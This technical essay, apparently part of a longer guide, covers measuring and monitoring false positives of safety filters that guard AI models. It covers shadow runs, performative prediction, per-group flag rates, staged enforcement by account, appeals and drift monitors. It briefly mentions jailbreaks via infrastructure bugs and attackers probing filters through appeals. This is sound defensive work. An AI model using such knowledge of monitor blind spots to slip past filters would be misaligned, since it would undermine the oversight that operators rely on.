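In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of models that change the data they are applied to. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) adds the opposite case, in which a new model predicts less risk, the lender offers cheaper loans, and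 some borrowers who had looked risky can then repay. The lender can't tell from past loan records alone how borrowers would do under the new model.

In the theory, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arrive while that model is in use. The performative risk of model θ is its average error on D(θ). The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the average error of a model θ′ on D(θ).

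These definitions make it possible to state the enforcement gap exactly. Write 0 for the system without blocking and F for the system with the new filter enforced, and let the error be 1 for each wrongly flagged exchange and 0 for every other exchange. Then:

what the shadow run estimates = DPR(0, F)

what the operator wants to know = DPR(F, F)

enforcement gap = DPR(F, F) − DPR(0, F)

Both terms use the same filter, so the gap comes entirely from the change in traffic. A longer run and better labels improve the estimate of DPR(0, F), but they don't reduce the gap.

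Teams often retrain a model when its data changes. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the effect of retraining with a biased coin. To put numbers into their formulas, suppose an event happens 70% of the time when the model predicts 50%, and each percentage point the prediction rises above 50% makes the event 0.2 points more likely. A model trained on the old data predicts 70%, but once it is in use, the event happens 74% of the time. The team retrains the model to predict 74%, and the event then happens 74.8% of the time. After a few more rounds, both the prediction and the outcome settle at 75%.

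Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from using it doesn't change it. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the error measure has certain mathematical properties and the data don't change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never produce a stable model.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest average error, which is the theory's own measure of how good a model is. In the coin example, a model that predicts 83% has a lower average error than the stable model, even though the event then happens only 77% of the time. Predicting 83% makes the event more likely, and therefore easier to predict. A content filter could lower its error in a similar way by driving off the people it wrongly flags. If every biologist left after a week of blocks, for example,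 the measured false positive rate would fall.

The theory fits content filters imperfectly. A high interest rate can cause a good borrower to default, but blocking a harmless question doesn't make it harmful. The policy labels from a shadow run therefore stay correct for the exchanges reviewers read, and blocking changes only the mix of later exchanges.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. This assumption fails when attackers share working jailbreaks, because an unchanged filter may face different attacks in its sixth month than in its first. The results on retraining require that a small change to the model changes the data only slightly. Turning on blocking for every flag at once is a large change, but an operator can lower the blocking threshold in steps, as Folini did with his firewall. The traffic then changes more gradually,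 and the operator has a chance to notice new behaviour before most users encounter the filter.

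## Deciding whether the estimate still holds and checking it after enforcement

A shadow run measures one filter on one model's traffic over a few weeks. By the time the operator turns on blocking, the filter, the model or the traffic may have changed, and blocking itself changes how people behave. The estimate still applies if six conditions hold, and the operator can test each one.

| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
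|---|---|---|
| Same traffic mix | Compare subjects, languages, customer types and filter scores with those in the shadow run | A group's share or the spread of scores shifts |
| Same filter and threshold | Re-score a fixed set of stored exchanges | Scores or decisions differ by more than rounding |
| Same guarded model | Run the filter in shadow mode on the new model's answers and label a sample of flags | The flag rate or the benign share leaves its earlier range |
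| Same place among other filters | Recount the flags that no other filter would stop | The number of additional blocks changes |
| Same policy | Have reviewers relabel old flags under the current policy | Labels change mostly in one direction |
| Reactions absent or measured | Enforce for some randomly chosen accounts | Blocks per account differ from the flags in the log |

The operator doesn't always have to start again when a test fails. If only the policy has changed, relabelling the stored flags is enough. If another filter has changed, the operator can recount from the logged decisions. The operator can also run a new version of an input filter on stored prompts. If the guarded model is replaced, the operator needs a new shadow run, because the stored answers came from the old model.

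The stored exchanges should go through the same system that will do the blocking. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks even when the classifier was sound, and they recommend testing the system end to end. A bug could also block harmless requests.

### Averages that hide a badly affected group

A stable overall rate doesn't mean that the filter flags every group at the same rate. For example, biologists might account for 0.5% of both users and exchanges and ask only harmless questions, yet the filter might flag 8% of those questions.

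| | Share of exchanges | Flag rate | Added to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists | 0.5% | 8% | 0.04 points |
| Everyone else | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.01 points |
| All users | 100% | 0.05% | |

The overall rate is only 0.05%, but a biologist's question is 800 times as likely to trigger a flag as anyone else's. If flags were independent, a biologist who asked 20 questions in a week would have an 81% chance of at least one flag.

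The overall rate also depends on the share of biologists. If that share doubled to 1%, the rate would rise to about 0.09%, although the filter would be no worse for anyone. An operator can correct for this by recalculating the average with the new shares, but only if it knows the rate for each group.

Biologists would account for about 4,000 of the 5,000 flags in ten million exchanges, so reviewers would soon notice the group. Its flag rate is harder to calculate because the operator also needs to know how many biology exchanges the filter didn't flag. A subject classifier can count biology exchanges, but it also has a base-rate problem. If it wrongly labels 0.5% of all other exchanges as biology, the group doubles from 50,000 to about 100,000 exchanges, and its flag rate appears to be 4% instead of 8%. Reviewers should check a sample from each group before anyone relies on the group's rate.

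Leong (2026) gives an example of such a group in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. A classifier trained to detect harmful prompts scored 62% of a set of creative writing prompts as unsafe. Leong excluded those prompts from the benign test traffic, so some may have been harmful. But an operator that cleans its benign data this way will remove the false positives it wants to count.

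The criteria for enforcement should include a ceiling on the false positive rate for each group that the filter is likely to affect, as well as an overall ceiling. The groups are best chosen before the run, because with enough groups, one will have a high rate by chance.

### How well thresholds transfer

Operators often set a threshold on a public dataset before they have any live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues did this with WildChat for three systems and later reported how much production traffic each system refused.

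| System | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| Exchange filter | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 0.1% for the second stage alone | 0.036% |

All three systems had production refusal rates below the target, by between 27% and 64%. The public dataset overestimated production refusals here, but no constant factor converts one rate into the other. The first two systems had the same target on the same dataset, yet one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. This may be partly because each guarded a different Claude model.

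The third system is a weaker test of transfer. It refuses an exchange only if the first stage escalates it, so the complete system could refuse at most 0.1% of WildChat and probably refused less. Some of the drop to 0.036% may have come from the first stage rather than the change in traffic.

Three systems from one company, all screening for the same kinds of weapons, can't show how other filters would behave. A company whose customers are mostly laboratories could easily see more refusals in production than on WildChat. A public dataset is good enough for choosing a shadow run's starting threshold, but the production rate has to be measured during the run.

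### Updates to the guarded model

Model updates are a particular risk for filters that read the guarded model's internal activations, since an update can change the activations even when the text looks the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the internal representations of two small Qwen models. They then simulated an update by adding noise to the representations without changing the classifiers.

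Before the noise, the classifiers ranked a random toxic comment above a random harmless one about 85% of the time. Afterwards they did so about half the time, no better than guessing. Their average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and they were confidently wrong on 38% of all test comments. An operator watching only the average confidence could have missed how much the ranking had worsened.

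The paper says the noise turns the representation by about one degree, but its formula implies about 31 degrees. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a typical length of 0.02 × √896, or about 0.6, while the representation has a length of 1. Sahoo and colleagues also didn't test any real model updates, so their results are better evidence that confidence is a poor warning sign than that small updates break filters.

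They recommend retraining such classifiers with every model update and testing them on newly labelled data. A filter that reads only text may not need retraining, but the operator still needs to check its flag rate, because a new model might write longer answers or explain chemistry in more detail, which would give the filter more text to flag.

### Enforcing for randomly chosen accounts

The operator can test five of the six conditions without blocking anyone. Measuring reactions requires an experiment in which the operator enforces the filter for some accounts and keeps the others in shadow mode. The filter scores both groups the same way.

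Randomising single requests would be simpler but would mix the two groups. Suppose the operator blocks each flagged request with a 50% chance. A student whose question is blocked resends it, and it gets through. The second request counts as shadow traffic, although it exists only because of the block. The student also gets an answer after one retry, whereas full enforcement might have blocked every attempt. Attackers could also keep trying until a request got through, a problem that led Stripe to randomise whole checkout sessions.

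Randomising by account keeps most retries in the same group as the original request. The operator can combine each account's key with a secret value to calculate a fixed number from 0 to 99. It can then enforce the filter for accounts numbered 0, later for those numbered 0 to 4, and so on, so that no account switches back and forth. Business customers should be assigned by organisation, because employees may share software and compare results. People with several accounts can still end up in both groups, and attackers may move to accounts where the filter isn't enforced.

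Before an account's first block, its users get the same answers in either group, so the share of accounts with at least one flag should be nearly the same in both. If it isn't, the enforced version may be running different code, delays may be changing how people use the service, or the assignment may not be random.

Users react after their first flag. The operator can compare how many further flags each account receives, how many users leave, and how often users finish the task they started.

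Widening enforcement in steps is safer. A first step of 1% for several days is enough to find agents that resend blocked requests endlessly, broken notices and overloaded fallback models. Later steps of 5%, 25% and 50% bring in more kinds of customers and allow more precise comparisons. Before each step, operators should write down which results would make them stop or reverse the rollout.

Some effects appear only at full scale. While the operator enforces the filter on only 1% of accounts, attackers have little reason to share ways around it, and few developers will rewrite their programs to handle refusals. The fallback model also receives only a hundredth of the extra load it would get at full enforcement. A good result at 1% justifies going to 5%, but the operator has to keep measuring.

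### How many units the comparison needs

Small differences between rare events take a lot of traffic to detect. For two groups of equal size, with rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula is:

units per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.06% requires 7.84 × 0.0010994 ÷ 0.0001², or about 862,000 units per group. On average, 431 of them would be flagged in one group and 517 in the other.

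| Rate in the shadow group | Rate under enforcement | Independent units per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.055% | 3,290,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 862,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.075% | 157,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 47,000 |
| 0.05% | 0.20% | about 9,000 |

Even a 1% step can therefore reveal a fourfold jump in blocks, but a rise of a fifth takes a much larger experiment.

This sample size is for independent exchanges, but exchanges from the same account aren't independent. If each account sends 20 exchanges and the correlation between their flags is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The operator then needs about 2.5 million exchanges per group, from 125,000 accounts. Retries make flags from the same account more alike, so the number needed could be higher.

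Unequal groups also need more traffic for the same precision. With 5% of accounts under enforcement, the comparison takes about 491,000 independent units in the small group and 9.3 million in the large one, almost six times the total for an equal split. The 50% step is therefore the best time for a precise comparison.

The shadow and enforced flag rates may differ even if the observed difference isn't statistically significant. Suppose the filter flags 50 of 100,000 units in the shadow group and 55 of 100,000 under enforcement. The difference is 0.005 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.015 to +0.025, so enforcement could have raised the rate by half.

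In a non-inferiority test, the operator instead assumes that enforcement is unacceptably worse until the data rule that out. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses such a test to decide whether a classifier is still accurate enough on new data, and the only possible results are "suitable" and "inconclusive". For the content filter, the operator might widen enforcement only if the upper end of the interval is below +0.01 points. The example would be inconclusive, so the operator would have to collect more data.

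If the operator checks the result every day and stops at the first good one, that result is more likely to be due to chance. The operator should set its decision dates in advance and stop early only if something goes badly wrong.

The formula compares all flags, right or wrong. To compare false positives, reviewers have to label flags from both groups without knowing which group each came from. That is difficult if only the shadow group has complete answers.

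### When exceptions are too dangerous

Stripe fills in missing outcomes by letting some flagged payments through. In the running example, letting a random 5% of flagged answers through would release about 38 of the 750 harmful ones. Releasing fewer of the high-scoring answers, as Manapat recommends for payments, would lower that number but not to zero, and even one harmful answer might be too many for a weapons filter.

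The operator can instead show the user the normal block and, for a random sample of flags, have the model finish the answer in the background. Reviewers then label the whole exchange, as they would in a shadow run. Because the finished answers stay inside the company, the operator has no reason to sample high-scoring flags less often and can give every flag the same chance of selection. This avoids the rare, heavily weighted cases that made Stripe's estimates jump.

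The user never replies to a withheld answer, so it shows only what the model would have written next. With agents, the record usually ends even sooner, because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and the system shouldn't run a tool for a request it has blocked. The operator also has to store answers that may include weapons instructions. Only a few reviewers should have access to them, and the operator should delete each answer soon after it is labeled. The privacy terms also need to allow the operator to generate and keep these answers, since a user whose request was refused may not expect that.

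Reviewing only the blocked inputs takes fewer resources and avoids generating dangerous text. But if the policy concerns the answer, reviewers can't label every prompt from the input alone. If the labels for 80 of 400 blocked prompts depend on what the model would have written, the operator can generate the withheld answers for only those 80.

A fallback answers the user with a weaker model and lets the conversation continue, so the operator learns more about what the user wanted than it would from a refusal. However, a harmless answer may mean either that the question was harmless or that the weaker model lacked the knowledge to give a dangerous one. Fallbacks are therefore better evidence about the user's experience than about whether the flag was right. An operator could randomly assign flagged accounts to a refusal or a fallback to find out which causes more retries, provided the weaker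 model is safe enough for all of them.

### Appeals and complaints

Complaints cost nothing to collect and can arrive within minutes of a wrong block. In Manapat's hypothetical example, a business reports a high false positive rate because good customers have complained about blocked payments. The business has found a real problem, but it can't tell from the complaints how high the rate is.

Most people who are wrongly blocked probably won't report it. Someone with a casual question may rephrase it or go elsewhere, and automated requests generate no complaints. A customer who gets a good answer from the fallback model may not mind the switch. Professional users who need the blocked answer have more reason to write in, so complaints can overrepresent them while still greatly undercounting wrong blocks.

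Complaints that reviewers confirm give a minimum number of wrong blocks, say 125 in a month. To estimate the total, the operator can divide that number by the share of wrongly blocked users who complain, which it can estimate from a random sample. Suppose reviewers find 340 benign flags in a sample of 400, each from a different user, and 10 of those 340 users complained. The reporting rate is 10/340, or about 2.9%, and dividing 125 by it gives about 4,250 wrong blocks. But with only 10 complaints in the sample, the reporting rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.3%, so the total could be between about 2,300 and 7,800. The random sample alone gives a much narrower range for the total.

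Complaints are more useful for finding rare mistakes. If one kind of error causes 10 wrong blocks among 5,000 flags, a random sample of 400 flags has a 43% chance of including none of them. One detailed complaint, from a vaccine researcher for example, could reveal the error.

Attackers can appeal too. Someone whose request was rightly blocked may claim to be a student, either to get the answer or to learn what the filter allows. A group could also send many appeals about one subject in the hope that the operator will loosen the filter. Reviewers should judge the exchange, not how persuasive the appeal is. If possible, they should label appealed exchanges mixed with randomly chosen ones, without knowing which are which. An appeal shouldn't automatically lift a block or go into the filter's training data unchecked.

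A falling number of appeals is ambiguous. The filter may have improved, users may have learned that appeals don't help, or the complaint button may have become harder to find.

### Watching for drift

Traffic keeps changing after full enforcement. Labelled samples show whether the filter's mistakes have changed too, but labelling takes time, so several recent methods try to detect drift without labels.

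The flag rate is the simplest signal. In the running example, 5,000 flags over 28 days come to about 179 a day. If they were independent, the daily count would rarely exceed 219. Real flags come in bursts, so the operator should base the limit for daily flags on the ordinary variation in its own log. When a filter flags so little, a large rise in false positives raises the flag count unless correct flags fall at the same time. Counting flags separately for each subject makes it easier to see which users are affected.

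More elaborate monitors use all of the filter's scores. Leong tested one that compares the last 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference set. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, the gap at 0.2 is 30 percentage points. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a limit chosen on harmless traffic.

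The main test used 800 combinations of classifier, type of shift, random seed and window size. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams, but Leong counted only the 694 (87%) in which it raised the alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100, the monitor detected the shift after about 40 prompts on average.

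This was an easy test, because the traffic changed all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation with a smaller, constant change, the monitor reached 80% detection only when shifted prompts made up 20% of the traffic. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached it at only 4% but took about 930 prompts. In the running example, harmful exchanges are 0.01% of traffic, so an attack campaign could multiply them by a hundred, to 1%, and still be well below both limits. A new group of wrongly flagged users could be just as hard to detect.

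Ordinary variety in the traffic also caused false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Two runs of the same CUSUM experiment gave false alarm rates of about 7% and 100%, and Leong makes no claim about CUSUM's reliability.

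Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a busy service. The best rate in the main test was 2.0% per stream of 500 harmless prompts. At that rate, ten million exchanges, or 20,000 such streams, would produce about 400 false alarms. An operator handling that many exchanges would do better to compare whole days than windows of 100 prompts. Leong also stresses that the test measured changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. Many harmless changes, such as a new coding product, would set it off.

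A monitor by Sandoval and Topcu uses the safety classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each decision disagrees with the operator's policy. It has separate estimators for "safe" and "unsafe" decisions, because a wrong "safe" decision misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" decision blocks something harmless. An alarm from the "unsafe" estimator therefore suggests false positives.

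They tested the method on the classifier Llama Guard 3 by gradually mixing new kinds of prompts and answers into recorded traffic. For ten categories of harm, the method raised an alarm in all 100 runs, when the new material made up a median of 11.5% of the traffic. For two campaigns of harmless material that the classifier wrongly blocked, the method raised an alarm in all 20 runs, at a median of 5.7%. It also gave false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

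That sensitivity may suit a classifier that makes many mistakes, and this one already blocked about 4% of the safe items in the dataset. For a filter that flags 0.05% of traffic, the flag rate would make waste obvious long before it reached 5.7%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's scores also detected all 100 harm campaigns, only slightly later than the estimators (at 13.4%) and with no false alarms in the 90 clean runs. The advantage of the estimators is that they show which kind of mistake has increased.

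Sandoval and Topcu can also use the estimators to reverse decisions that are probably wrong, and they repair the estimators with new labels after an alarm. The repair worked in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, typically with 600 labels. But reversing decisions can also create false positives. On one dataset, the share of safe items that Llama Guard 3 blocked rose from 4.9% to 8.0%, because the correction also caught much more harm. Each repair changes the filter, so repairing it automatically also invalidates the filter's shadow estimate.

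After each repair, the new material also became part of the reference traffic, and in two of five longer simulations a later campaign then raised no alarm. The drift was artificial throughout, and the data were single-turn English exchanges. The method also needs access to the classifier's internals, which a customer of a commercial filter usually doesn't have.

Monitoring several signals at once can reveal changes that an overall measure misses. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked changes in the text, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, its predictions of toxicity, and the toxic comments it missed. On two sets of online comments, the more specific monitors picked up changes in harm that the general text monitor didn't. They retrained the model on examples it was likely to get wrong, a quarter of them harmless comments it was likely to flag. On the harder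 dataset, recall rose from 71% to 85%.

The system is designed mainly to find missed harm. It has no monitor specifically for false positives, but it does track the share of comments that the model predicts to be toxic, which is effectively a flag rate. The monitor for missed harm needs labels, or a substitute such as delayed reviews. Any of seven measures can trigger retraining, so if each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 30% of checks would produce at least one.

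Monitoring overall accuracy would be of little use for a filter against rare harm. The content filter in the running example is 99.955% accurate, but a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. Pouget and colleagues estimate whether accuracy on unlabelled data has dropped by more than a chosen margin, and in one test on satellite images they detected every drop of more than three percentage points. If the content filter wrongly flagged an extra 2% of all traffic, the drop in its accuracy would still be within a three-point margin. Pouget and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee their estimates will stay calibrated on new kinds of data without further assumptions.

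When any of these monitors raises an alarm, the operator should label a new sample, because the alarm doesn't provide a new estimate. By labeling 400 flags from before the alarm and 400 from after it, reviewers could reliably detect a change of about seven percentage points in the share of flags that are benign, such as a rise from 85% to 92%. Since some changes trigger no alarm, the operator should also label a random sample on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, and after every update to the filter or the guarded model.
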